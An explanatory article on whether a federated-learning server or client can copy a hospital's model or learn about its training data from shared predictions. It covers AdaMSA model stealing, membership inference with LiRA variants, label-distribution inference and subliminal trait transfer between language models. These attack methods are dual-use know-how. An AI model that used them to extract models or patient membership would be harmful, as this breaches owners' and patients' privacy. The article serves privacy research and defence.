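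A client can disguise its model's width. Carlini and colleagues added small random components to GPT-2 Small's logits so that its width appeared to be 1,024. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) also proposes defences that hide the width. These defences protect the architecture, but leave the predictions accurate enough for someone to imitate the model's behaviour.

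### Other ways to keep a model secret

Owners who are willing to use a common architecture can protect their models in other ways. Secure aggregation hides each client's weights from the server by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the sum. Using the single weight from the FedAvg example, suppose Hospitals A and B agree on a mask of 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 9. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

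| | Weighted contribution | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.30 | +5 + 2 | 7.30 |
| Hospital B | 0.06 | −5 + 9 | 4.06 |
| Hospital C | 0.08 | −2 − 9 | −10.92 |
| Sum | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |

The server learns the correct average, 0.44, but not any hospital's own weight. (Real protocols use arithmetic that makes each masked number look random.) The server and the other hospitals still get a working averaged model that partly reflects Hospital A's data. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, can hide the average from the server too if only the clients have the key.

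Hiding the joint model from the clients as well requires encrypted training. *FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) splits each weight into random shares. For example, a weight of 0.50 could become 8.13 and −7.63, and no one can learn anything about the weight from just one of them. Pairs of clients train the model together on shares of its weights and of their data, and two servers combine the results without reconstructing them. At least one server must be trustworthy, and the two must not cooperate to reveal the shares. FuSeFL trained up to 13 times as fast as AriaNN, an earlier method, but it doesn't protect against clients that send corrupted updates.

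FuSeFL protects a model that belongs to one owner while other organisations help train it. The hospitals in the example want to improve and keep their own models, so a joint model that none of them can see would not meet their needs.

Trusted hardware can also protect the clients' weights. The server averages them in an isolated part of a processor that the server's operator cannot read, then sends the result to the clients. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) note in *Federated Inference* that this is efficient but requires trust in the hardware, which attackers can sometimes spy on through side channels such as timing.

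Watermarking can help an owner show that someone else's model is a copy, but it doesn't keep the model secret. The owner trains the model to give unusual responses to certain inputs, or puts a recognisable pattern in its weights, and can later look for these in a suspected copy. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini point out that this only helps to detect theft after it has happened.

| Method | Does the server see a client's own model? | What do the other clients see? | Can architectures differ? |
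|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weight sharing | Yes | The averaged model | No |
| Secure aggregation | No, only the average | The averaged model | No |
| Homomorphic encryption of weights | No, if it lacks the key | The averaged model | No |
| Encrypted training (FuSeFL) | No | No readable model | No |
| Trusted hardware | No, if the hardware is secure | The averaged model | No |
| Watermarking | Yes, if used with plain weight sharing | The averaged model | No |
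| Prediction sharing | No, only its predictions | The combined predictions | Yes |

*On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (Maity and Chakrabarti, 2025) measures protection against outsiders who intercept messages as the expected squared distance between a client's weights and the eavesdropper's estimate of them. When clients upload complete weights, as in FedAvg, the protection is zero. If they upload only the changes, some protection remains even when the eavesdropper intercepts every upload, because the eavesdropper, unlike the server, doesn't know the client's starting weights.

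Sometimes the server's model is the one that needs protection. *Generalized and Personalized Federated Learning with Black-Box Foundation Models via Orthogonal Transformations* (Kong, Yeom and colleagues, 2025) lets clients use a provider's large image model only as a black box that turns images into embeddings. The clients train a small classifier on top and upload only that classifier. The provider keeps its weights secret, but the number of values in each embedding reveals the model's width, which an attacker would otherwise have to calculate from logits.

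### Hiding the predictions as well

Seo and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call federated inference, in which organisations use their trained models together without training them further. For example, a hospital could submit an X-ray and get a combined diagnosis from several hospitals' models. The system must hide the X-ray and each model's weights and prediction, and may reveal only the combined diagnosis. FedMD would not meet this standard because its server sees every hospital's predictions.

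FedSEI splits both the models and the input into random shares and distributes them among several computing parties. The parties calculate and combine the predictions without seeing any of them. Encrypting predictions during training would bring prediction sharing closer to this level of secrecy, but would require more computation.

Federated inference also gives an owner more control than prediction sharing does. Hospital A can charge for each diagnosis and withdraw its model at any time, whereas in prediction sharing its partners keep the improvements to their own models. However, a customer of a federated inference system could collect many combined diagnoses and train a model on them, so hiding the individual predictions doesn't fully protect the group's joint behaviour from copying.

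### What trade secret law requires

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) protects information that is not generally known or readily accessible to specialists and has commercial value because it is secret. The person who controls the information must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 similarly requires "reasonable measures". Neither text specifies what is reasonable for a machine-learning model. Hospital A would have a stronger case that it protected its weights if it kept them in-house than if it handed them to a server without any restrictions.

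The law gives less protection to information that someone works out from the predictions. The US act does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to obtain a secret. The EU directive allows people to study and test an object they lawfully possess, unless they have a legal duty not to acquire the secret. A server operator who calculates a network's width from logits Hospital A sent voluntarily might therefore be acting lawfully. Before sending predictions, Hospital A could require the operator by contract to use them only for the consensus, to delete them afterwards and not to analyse or copy the model.

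## Can the server build a working copy of a client's model?

Knowledge distillation and model copying are the same operation, training one model on another's outputs. People call it copying, or stealing, when the owner has not agreed to it. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, point out that a distillation method can be used to steal a model if it needs only the outputs of a finished teacher. In prediction sharing, Hospital A sends such outputs to the server in every round. The server can train a network on them while following the protocol, and the hospital cannot notice.

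Researchers judge a copy mainly by its accuracy and its agreement with the original. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy classifies correctly. Agreement, also called fidelity, is the share for which the copy chooses the same class as the original, whether or not that class is correct. If two models each misclassify 2 of 10 X-rays, and no X-ray is misclassified by both, each has an accuracy of 80% but their agreement is 60%.

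### How a federation differs from a commercial service

Most research on copying assumes an attacker who queries an online service. Ahamed, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, tested this on a ResNet that five clients had trained by weight averaging. They trained it on half of the CIFAR-10 training images, reached 81.05% accuracy, and drew their queries from the other half. The copy was also a ResNet, which started from either random or pre-trained weights:

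| Queries | Random start: accuracy | Random start: agreement | Pre-trained: accuracy | Pre-trained: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52.55% | 52.74% | 67.27% | 68.30% |
| 10,000 | 58.65% | 58.71% | 70.27% | 70.30% |
| 20,000 | 65.90% | 66.04% | 73.89% | 73.67% |
| 25,000 | 68.07% | 68.15% | 75.61% | 74.69% |

With pre-trained weights, 5,000 queries worked almost as well as 25,000 without them. A FedMD server receives 5,000 predictions from each client in a single round, without paying for them or facing a query limit. Over 20 rounds it collects 100,000 per client, although the client's model keeps changing.

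An outside attacker does have one advantage, a free choice of inputs. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to produce images on which the copy and the original model disagree most, then queried the original with them. Without any real images, their copies reached 99% of the original's accuracy on house numbers (the SVHN dataset) after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million. At 5,000 images per round, a federation would need 400 rounds to produce 2 million predictions and 4,000 rounds to produce 20 million.

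Schemes differ in how much choice the server has over the data clients use. Shi and colleagues note that the server commonly selects which examples from the public dataset the clients use in each round. It could pick the images that reveal the most about one client, but it could not create new ones unless it also supplied the dataset.

### The AdaMSA attack

In *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed the Adaptive Model Stealing Attack (AdaMSA) for an honest-but-curious server that cannot choose the public images. The server has the unlabelled public images and the logits that one client, the victim, sent for them in each round. It has no information about the victim's architecture, training settings or private data distribution. The goal is to build a model that is as accurate as possible on the victim's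 kind of data.

For each public image, the server first combines the victim's logits $p^t$ from the latest round $T$ and the $T_0$ rounds before it. Later rounds get more weight:

$$\hat p^{\,T} = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} \frac{t}{Z}\, p^t, \qquad Z = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} t$$

With $T = 10$ and $T_0 = 3$, the server uses rounds 7 to 10. Since 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 34, the weights are 7/34, 8/34, 9/34 and 10/34. Suppose Hospital A's model changed its mind about one X-ray during these rounds:

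| Round | Weight | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.206 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.235 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.265 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.294 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Target for the copy | | 3.35 | 2.21 | 0 |

The server then trains its copy to give the same class probabilities as the victim's model on every public image, by minimising the cross-entropy between the two. This cross-entropy equals, up to a constant, the distillation loss with a temperature of 1 and no correct labels. The server can repeat the training in any round to copy the victim's model as it is in that round.

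Averaging helps because the victim's recent versions make slightly different mistakes, as models in an ensemble do. Very early versions are too poorly trained to help. On house numbers, the copy's accuracy rose from 68.99% with $T_0 = 0$ to 71.25% with $T_0 = 3$, then fell to 71.09% with $T_0 = 4$. Using earlier versions therefore adds only about two points, and most of the copy's accuracy comes from a single round.

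The formula also assumes that clients predict on the same public images in every round. FedMD draws a new random subset each round, so its server would have four recent sets of logits for few images. The server could still train on each round's logits separately.

### How accurate the copies were

Wan and colleagues tested the attack on federations of ten clients with small convolutional networks. In one setting the private images were handwritten characters, with 30 images per client and 10 rounds of training. In the other two they were house numbers, with 1,000 images per client and 30 rounds. The public images came either from the same dataset as the private ones or from a different one. All accuracies are for the private task:

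| Private images | Public images | Victim's model | Copy from the final round's logits | Copy with AdaMSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters (EMNIST) | More of the same | 83.43% | 80.10% | 83.79% |
| Characters (EMNIST) | Digits (MNIST) | 82.97% | 79.43% | 82.68% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | More of the same | 71.11% | 68.77% | 71.25% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 53.57% | 52.21% | 53.78% |
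| House numbers (SVHN) | Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 51.14% | 51.17% | 53.54% |

The AdaMSA copies were about as accurate as the victim's model in every row. Most results varied by about one percentage point between runs, so 71.25% and 71.11% are effectively equal. Where a copy was more accurate than the original, Wan and colleagues attribute the gain to distillation, which can make a student generalise better than its teacher.

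Sending predictions only once did not prevent copying. In a version of the house-number test with a single round of communication, the victim's model reached 63.41% accuracy and the three kinds of copy reached 59.66% to 62.49%.

The attack also worked when the victim's architecture differed from the server's. The server used a network with two convolutional layers, while the victims had two or three layers of various widths, or were AlexNets, which have eight layers. The copy of an AlexNet reached 75.33%, compared with 75.10% for the original. The worst copy fell 1.8 points short of its original. Using a different architecture therefore does little to stop the server from copying a client's behaviour.

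To test skewed data, Wan and colleagues divided the house numbers among the clients with a Dirichlet distribution, where a lower parameter means more skew:

| Dirichlet parameter | Victim, public house numbers | Copy | Victim, public photographs | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.99% | 64.02% | 47.30% | 47.57% |
| 1 | 66.32% | 66.26% | 49.04% | 49.11% |
| 10 | 70.36% | 69.79% | 54.01% | 54.03% |
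| 100 | 71.09% | 71.21% | 54.24% | 54.20% |

Skew made the victim's model less accurate, and the copy's accuracy fell too. These tests stop at 0.5, a milder skew than the 0.1 that Shi and colleagues used in their accuracy comparison, and don't cover a hospital that holds cases of only one disease.

### Do unrelated public images prevent copying?

Using photographs instead of images of house numbers as the public data lowered the copy's accuracy from about 71% to 54%. But it lowered the accuracy of the client's own model by as much, so the client protected its model only by giving up some of the benefit of joining the federation.

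House numbers are also an unusually easy target. Truong and colleagues measured how well a copy could do when the attacker used various existing images instead of the original's training data:

| Original's task | Images used for copying | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (original: 95.5%) | CIFAR-100 | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (original: 95.5%) | House numbers | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (original: 95.5%) | Handwritten digits | 37.2% |
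| House numbers | Random noise | Over 84% |

Recognising digits is simple enough for a copy to learn from a model's responses to noise. Copying a model that recognises animals and vehicles in photographs required images similar to its training data. Wan and colleagues used unrelated images only for the easy digit task, so their results give little indication of how well everyday photographs would work for copying a chest X-ray model.

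Truong and colleagues suspect that gathering a dataset good enough to copy a model for a complex task may cost nearly as much as training one from scratch. A federation removes that obstacle because its members have already found public images on which their models can learn from one another, and the server has those images too.

Wan and colleagues support their experiments with a mathematical bound. They imagine a public dataset in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the images comes from the same source as the private data and the rest from somewhere else. For any model $h$, including the server's copy,

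$$\left|\epsilon_{\text{mix}}(h) - \epsilon_{\text{priv}}(h)\right| \le (1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12\, d + \lambda\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{mix}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{priv}}$ are the model's error rates on the mixed public data and on private data. The divergence $d$, between 0 and 2, measures how well models of this type can distinguish the two sources. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error a single model could have on both sources.

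Suppose a copy has an error rate of 10% on the public images, $d$ is 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If all the public images come from the private source, the error on private data is also 10%. If half do, the two error rates differ by at most 20 points, so the error on private data is at most 30%. If none do, the error on private data is at most 50%, but it could still be 10% or even zero. The bound limits the copy's error on private data but sets no minimum, so it cannot show that using unrelated public images is safe for the client.

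The bound is also least informative in the case that matters most, when models can easily tell the sources apart. Then $d$ approaches 2 and the bound allows any error rate. If the public images are photographs of dogs and ships, they have no correct house number, so the copy's error rate on them has no clear meaning.

### Is it really a copy of that client's model?

Similar accuracy doesn't show that a copy makes the same predictions as the original model. A model with 71.11% accuracy and a copy with 71.25% could agree on 99.9% of test images, or on as few as 42.4% if each got right every image the other got wrong. Wan and colleagues did not report how often the models and their copies agreed.

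In Wan and colleagues' main experiments, the models would reach similar accuracies even without an attack, because each of the ten clients had a random share of the same data and all of them trained on the same consensus. Every participant was meant to end up with a good model for the same task. In DS-FL, the server also trains a model on the consensus as part of the method. Wan and colleagues did not compare their copies with such a model, so readers cannot tell from their figures how much the server gained by singling out one client's logits.

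A better test would measure how often the copy agrees with the victim and with each of the other nine clients, especially on images that the victim gets wrong. If the copy agreed no more with the victim than with the others, the server would have learned what the clients' models have in common. The test would be more informative with strongly skewed data, because the clients' models would differ more.

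Research on distillation suggests that agreement would be far from perfect. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often predict very differently from their teachers, even when they have the capacity to match them exactly. In one experiment with two networks of the same design, adding artificial images to the distillation data raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time, even though the attacker knew the original's training data and settings. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) achieved complete agreement on test images, but only for small networks with one hidden layer, and its method doesn't extend to deeper ones.

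A copy's accuracy is an uncertain guide to how often it agrees with the original model. In image classification, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students that agreed more with their teacher also gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relationship in language models. In the five-client ResNet tests by Ahamed and colleagues, accuracy and agreement differed by no more than about a point, but the gap was wider in some of their other tests. For example, after 25,000 queries, a pre-trained copy of a centrally trained ResNet had 75.77% accuracy but only 70.88% agreement.

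The right measure depends on the server operator's goal. A competitor that plans to sell diagnoses needs accuracy, even if its model makes different mistakes from Hospital A's. An attacker who wants to study the original through the copy needs agreement between the two. For example, the attacker could search the copy for small changes to an X-ray that alter the diagnosis, then try them on Hospital A's model. An accurate copy is the more serious threat to Hospital A's licence fees, and there is stronger evidence that the server can build one.

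### What could another client copy?

In FedMD, other hospitals receive only the consensus. For the earlier X-ray, Hospitals A, B and C sent (4, 2, 0), (4, 0, 2) and (1, 4, 1) and got back (3, 2, 1). Hospital B can multiply the consensus by three, subtract its own logits to get (5, 6, 1), and halve the result to get the average of Hospitals A and C, (2.5, 3, 0.5). It could train a copy on these averages, but the copy would combine its two partners' models, and Hospital B could not separate them. The mixture becomes harder to trace to any one hospital as the federation grows.

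Rules that favour well-informed clients weaken this protection, and on images of a rare disease they leave the hospital with the most valuable data least protected. In the example with familiarity weights, only Hospital C had seen tuberculosis, and it gave a tuberculosis X-ray the probabilities (0.107, 0.787, 0.107). With the unsmoothed weights, the consensus was (0.14, 0.76, 0.10), so the other two hospitals received Hospital C's prediction almost unchanged.

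A contract could forbid the server from training on Hospital A's individual logits, but the other hospitals have to train on the combined logits for the collaboration to work.

### Copying through outputs unrelated to the task

A server that trains on Hospital A's class scores learns from the same outputs it is meant to reproduce. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on traits through outputs that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

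*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three auxiliary outputs that played no part in its training. A student network learned only to match the three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It then classified over half of the test digits correctly, although its training had included no digits or labels.

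The student and teacher started from the same weights. Suppose training then moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any noise image, the teacher's auxiliary outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. Comparing this with the teacher's own movement gives

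$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the image shows. With different starting weights, the gap between the outputs also reflects the initial difference between the two networks, so the argument fails. In a similar experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026) found that the student reached 75.16% accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.52%, about the level of guessing, without them.

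Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found that the student's and teacher's hidden layers can start from different weights, or even have different architectures, as long as their output layers are compatible. When the student's layer for classifying digits was random, the student did no better than guessing.

A server normally has neither the starting weights nor the output layer of Hospital A's model, so it could not use this route. It doesn't need to, because the hospital sends the class scores themselves, and the server can train the copy's output layer on them. This is why copying through unrelated images can work with different starting weights, as in Wan and colleagues' experiments.

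Shared starting weights are more common among language models, because several clients may adapt the same public model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small language models a preference for some animal and had them write number sequences. They trained other models on the numbers and measured how much more likely those became to name the animal:

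| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer did not require shared starting weights, but it was much weaker without them. The gap narrowed when students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which is the kind of message clients exchange in prediction sharing. With this training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The texts did not mention bears, but the probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, including animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss for one pair of differently sized models, almost none of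 the preference passed on. Much of the apparently subliminal transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary distillation through small probabilities.

The effect extends beyond preferences to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students acquired skills such as counting letters, and no prompt the researchers tried made the untrained model perform them as well. Hospitals that share a language model's full predictions on harmless public text could therefore pass on habits and abilities that are not evident in the text.

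### Could the owner prove that someone copied its model?

In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) argue that nobody can prevent every form of copying without making a model less accurate for its legitimate users. Defences that add noise to the logits or otherwise change them, such as Wan and colleagues' FedLP, face this trade-off. Maini and colleagues instead look for evidence of copying after it has happened. A copy learns indirectly from the owner's training data, so its predictions tend to be more confident on those records than on new ones.

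The owner tests the suspected model on some of the owner's private training records and on other records the owner never used for training, and estimates how far each record lies from the point where the model would change its answer. The difference between the two groups is too small to prove anything from one record, but it adds up over many. In tests on several image datasets, 50 training records were enough to identify a copy with more than 99% confidence. The owner doesn't have to retrain its model or add a watermark first.

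The method assumes that a legitimate model has learned nothing from the owner's data, which is not true inside a federation. Hospital B's model learns from Hospital A's predictions in every round, with Hospital A's consent, so it might also test positive. A positive result would be useful evidence against a server operator that had no permission to train a model, but much weaker evidence against a partner suspected of misusing the consensus, or against a company that bought its model from one.

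## Can the server tell what data a client trained on?

A model's extra confidence on its training records, which lets an owner recognise a stolen model, can also help a server find out whether a client trained on a particular patient's X-ray. This is called membership inference. A model's predictions also reflect how common each class was in its training data, so the server can use them to estimate what share of a client's records belongs to each class, which is called label distribution inference. Shi and colleagues designed both kinds of attack for a server that receives only predictions, and tested them on FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus with ten clients.

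### Estimating the mix of classes

A classifier that is unsure about an image tends to favour the classes it saw most often in training. Shi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with a surplus of cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of horses. Its average probabilities were 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck". The two over-represented classes ranked above every other wrong answer.

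To exploit this, the server chooses $n$ public images, with equal numbers from each class, and averages the probabilities that client $k$ assigns to them:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \operatorname{softmax}\big(z_k(x)\big)$$

Suppose 70% of Hospital A's records show pneumonia, 10% tuberculosis and 20% neither. Its model might give these average probabilities:

| | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Neither |
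|---|---|---|---|
| On public images of pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| On public images of tuberculosis | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| On public images of neither | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Server's estimate (average of the three rows) | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Hospital A's actual shares | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The estimate is within 8 percentage points of the truth for every class. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is 0.015, compared with 0.32 for a guess of one third for each class.

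The attack depends on the model's mistakes. A perfect classifier would assign a probability of 1 to the correct class of every public image, so its average prediction would be one third for each class whatever the hospital's records contained. Shi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the most skewed Purchase data, FedMD's clients were much more accurate than DS-FL's, and the server's estimates for them were much worse, with a divergence of 0.64 compared with 0.14 for DS-FL.

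These are some of the average divergences after ten rounds, where a lower number means a better estimate:

| Private data | α | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.93 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as public data | 10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
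| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as public data | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Purchase | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.11 |

With moderate skew (α = 1), DS-FL's server estimated each class's share of a client's CIFAR-10 images with an average error of about 3 percentage points, and about 11 points for the worst class. Even inaccurate estimates usually ranked the classes in the right order.

Random guesses are easy to beat, though. At α = 10 all clients have similar mixtures of classes, so guessing equal shares for every class would give an expected divergence of only about 0.05. With CIFAR-100 as the public dataset, the attack did no better than that. At α = 1 the same guess would give about 0.5, compared with 0.10 for the attack, so there the server does learn about a client's mixture of classes.

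The server's estimates did not get worse over the rounds, because clients train on their private data again before each upload. Increasing the number of public images from 5,000 to 10,000 improved the estimates slightly, lowering DS-FL's divergence from 0.10 to 0.07. FedMD leaked less than the other two methods on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues attribute this to its initial training on public data, which keeps the models from fitting their private data too closely. FedMD's advantage nearly vanished when the public images came from CIFAR-100.

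For a hospital, the estimate would reveal roughly what kinds of patients it treats, which a competitor might find useful. Some schemes, such as Bilbeisi and colleagues', collect this information openly.

### Was this patient in the training data?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts cancer. An attacker who learns that a patient's record was in the training data may conclude that the patient has cancer. How much membership reveals depends on the dataset. Hospital A's records include healthy people, so membership would show only that the patient had a chest X-ray there. If the hospital had trained its model only on patients from a tuberculosis clinic, membership would reveal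 the diagnosis.

High confidence alone is poor evidence, because models are also confident about easy images they have never seen. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore compare the target model with reference models. Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, takes the probability $p$ that a model gives to the record's correct class and rescales it:

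$$\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The rescaling spreads out probabilities close to 1, and the resulting scores roughly follow a bell curve. In the full attack, the attacker trains some reference models with the record and others without it, then calculates which group the target's score fits better. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes the cheaper offline version, which needs only models trained without the record. If their scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the membership score is

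$$\lambda = \Pr\big[Z \le \phi(p_{\text{target}})\big], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal N(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

A value near 1 means that a model that had never seen the record would rarely be so confident. Suppose Hospital A's model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.97 on two X-rays:

| | Hard X-ray | Easy X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from four reference models | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 |
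| Mean and standard deviation of their scores | 1.00 and 0.86 | 3.61 and 0.30 |
| Hospital A's probability and score | 0.97, score 3.48 | 0.97, score 3.48 |
| Membership score $\lambda$ | 0.998 | 0.33 |

Hospital A's model probably trained on the hard X-ray. Its confidence on the easy one is what any competent model would show.

The attacker then has to decide how high $\lambda$ must be to count as a match. A strict threshold misses some members but wrongly flags few non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue that average accuracy doesn't show whether an attack can identify anybody with confidence. They report the true positive rate (the share of members the attack finds) at a low false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). At a false positive rate of 1%, random guessing finds 1% of the members.

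### Where the server gets its reference models

Reference models should resemble the target model, except that they were not trained on the record. Training them the usual way requires labelled data similar to Hospital A's, which the server generally doesn't have. Shi and colleagues found two substitutes.

Co-op LiRA uses the other clients' models as references. The server adds the suspected record to the public images, so every client returns a prediction for it. The server estimates each client's mix of classes by the method above and keeps only the references whose estimated mix has a divergence of less than 0.1 from the target's. It then calculates $\lambda$ from their predictions. This requires no extra training, but it assumes that no other client holds the same record, and it needs enough similar clients. In the three-hospital federation, the server would have at most two references,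 too few for a reliable estimate of the spread.

Distillation-based LiRA trains its reference models on the target's own predictions, so the server can use it even if no other client is similar to the target. The server again adds the suspected record to the public images. It then trains 32 copies of the target model, each on the target's predictions for a random 80% of the public images, always leaving out the suspected record. The copies imitate the target's general behaviour without having seen the record or the target's prediction for it. If the target is much more confident on the record than its copies, the target probably trained on that record. In the tests, the copies had the same architecture as the target, which a server would not normally know.

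### How many members the attacks found

These are the true positive rates of distillation-based LiRA in the first round of collaboration, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Private data | α | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20.94% | 35.76% | 32.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 9.74% | 12.89% | 7.20% |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as public data | 10 | 11.20% | 34.61% | 28.28% |
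| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as public data | 0.1 | 7.79% | 11.34% | 5.61% |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 13.83% | 17.32% | 15.91% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.1 | 5.91% | 6.81% | 6.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 3.07% | 1.85% | 1.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 1.88% | 1.39% | 1.21% |
| Purchase | 10 | 1.94% | 5.91% | 2.43% |
| Purchase | 0.1 | 1.41% | 5.04% | 3.04% |

Shi and colleagues tested Co-op LiRA only at α = 10, where it found 20–22% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 2–3% on Fashion-MNIST with all three methods.

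At the highest figure, the chance that a patient's flagged record is really a member depends on how many of the suspected records are members. If the server tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it correctly flags 358 members and wrongly flags 10 non-members, so 97% of the flagged records are members. If only 100 of 10,000 suspected records are members, it correctly flags 36 members and wrongly flags 99 non-members, so only 27% of the flagged records are members.

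The large difference between CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST probably comes from overfitting, where a model performs much better on its training records than on new ones. With nearly balanced data, clients that trained alone did much worse on new CIFAR-10 images than on new Fashion-MNIST images. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's test error to its training error. They also warn that earlier evaluations often overstated the attack's success by choosing models that were overconfident on their training records. Shi and colleagues' clients made 20 passes over their private data before the first upload, so the CIFAR-10 figures may be higher than they would be for a hospital with a well-tuned model.

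The amount of private training before an upload matters in later rounds too. In Shi and colleagues' tests of DS-FL, the true positive rate rose from 8.10% with two passes per round to 15.43% with six. Distillation-based LiRA became less effective over the rounds and then levelled off, because learning from the consensus reduces overfitting. Co-op LiRA remained about equally effective throughout. Doubling the number of public images to 10,000 raised the distillation-based rate from 29.28% to 32.01% at α = 1, because the server had more predictions for making its references.

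Skewed data made the attack less effective. A model trained mostly on pneumonia cases is highly confident of pneumonia on every pneumonia X-ray, so the server can infer little from that confidence about whether a particular X-ray was in the training data. But these rates are averages over all of a client's records, so they don't show whether a hospital's few tuberculosis patients, whose X-rays are unusual in its training data, are as well protected.

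### Why FedMD sometimes leaks less

In Shi and colleagues' tests, FedMD's clients first trained on a labelled public dataset that contained the suspected records. Every client had therefore trained on those records, whether or not they were also in its private data, which made non-members look more like members. The later private training weakened this effect but did not remove it.

The protection depends partly on how the server carries out the attack. It disappears if the public data have no labels, because clients then skip the initial training. A server might also get around it by adding the suspected record only after that training. FedMD also did not always leak less than the other two methods. The distillation-based attack found slightly more members under FedMD on Fashion-MNIST, and so did co-op LiRA on both Fashion-MNIST and Purchase.

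Shi and colleagues say Cronus had lower rates than DS-FL because Cronus clients send probabilities instead of logits, which made the copies less faithful. But DS-FL clients also send probabilities in Itahara and colleagues' original design, so the figures for DS-FL may overstate what that design leaks. The explanation is also a weak reason to choose probabilities as a safeguard, because the server can largely recover the logits from them.

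### Is such a server still honest-but-curious?

Shi and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it doesn't alter the training procedure and these frameworks let the server select the public images. But both LiRA variants require the server to add a suspected private record to the public dataset, which goes beyond selecting images from an agreed one. If the hospitals had agreed on a published collection of X-rays, a server that added another patient's image would be breaking the protocol.

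The addition would also be visible to every client, because the server has to send them the X-ray to get their predictions. Sending it discloses a patient's image to all the hospitals. Hospital A could compare the public images with a published list or its own records and withhold its predictions for any that match, but that does not stop the leak completely.

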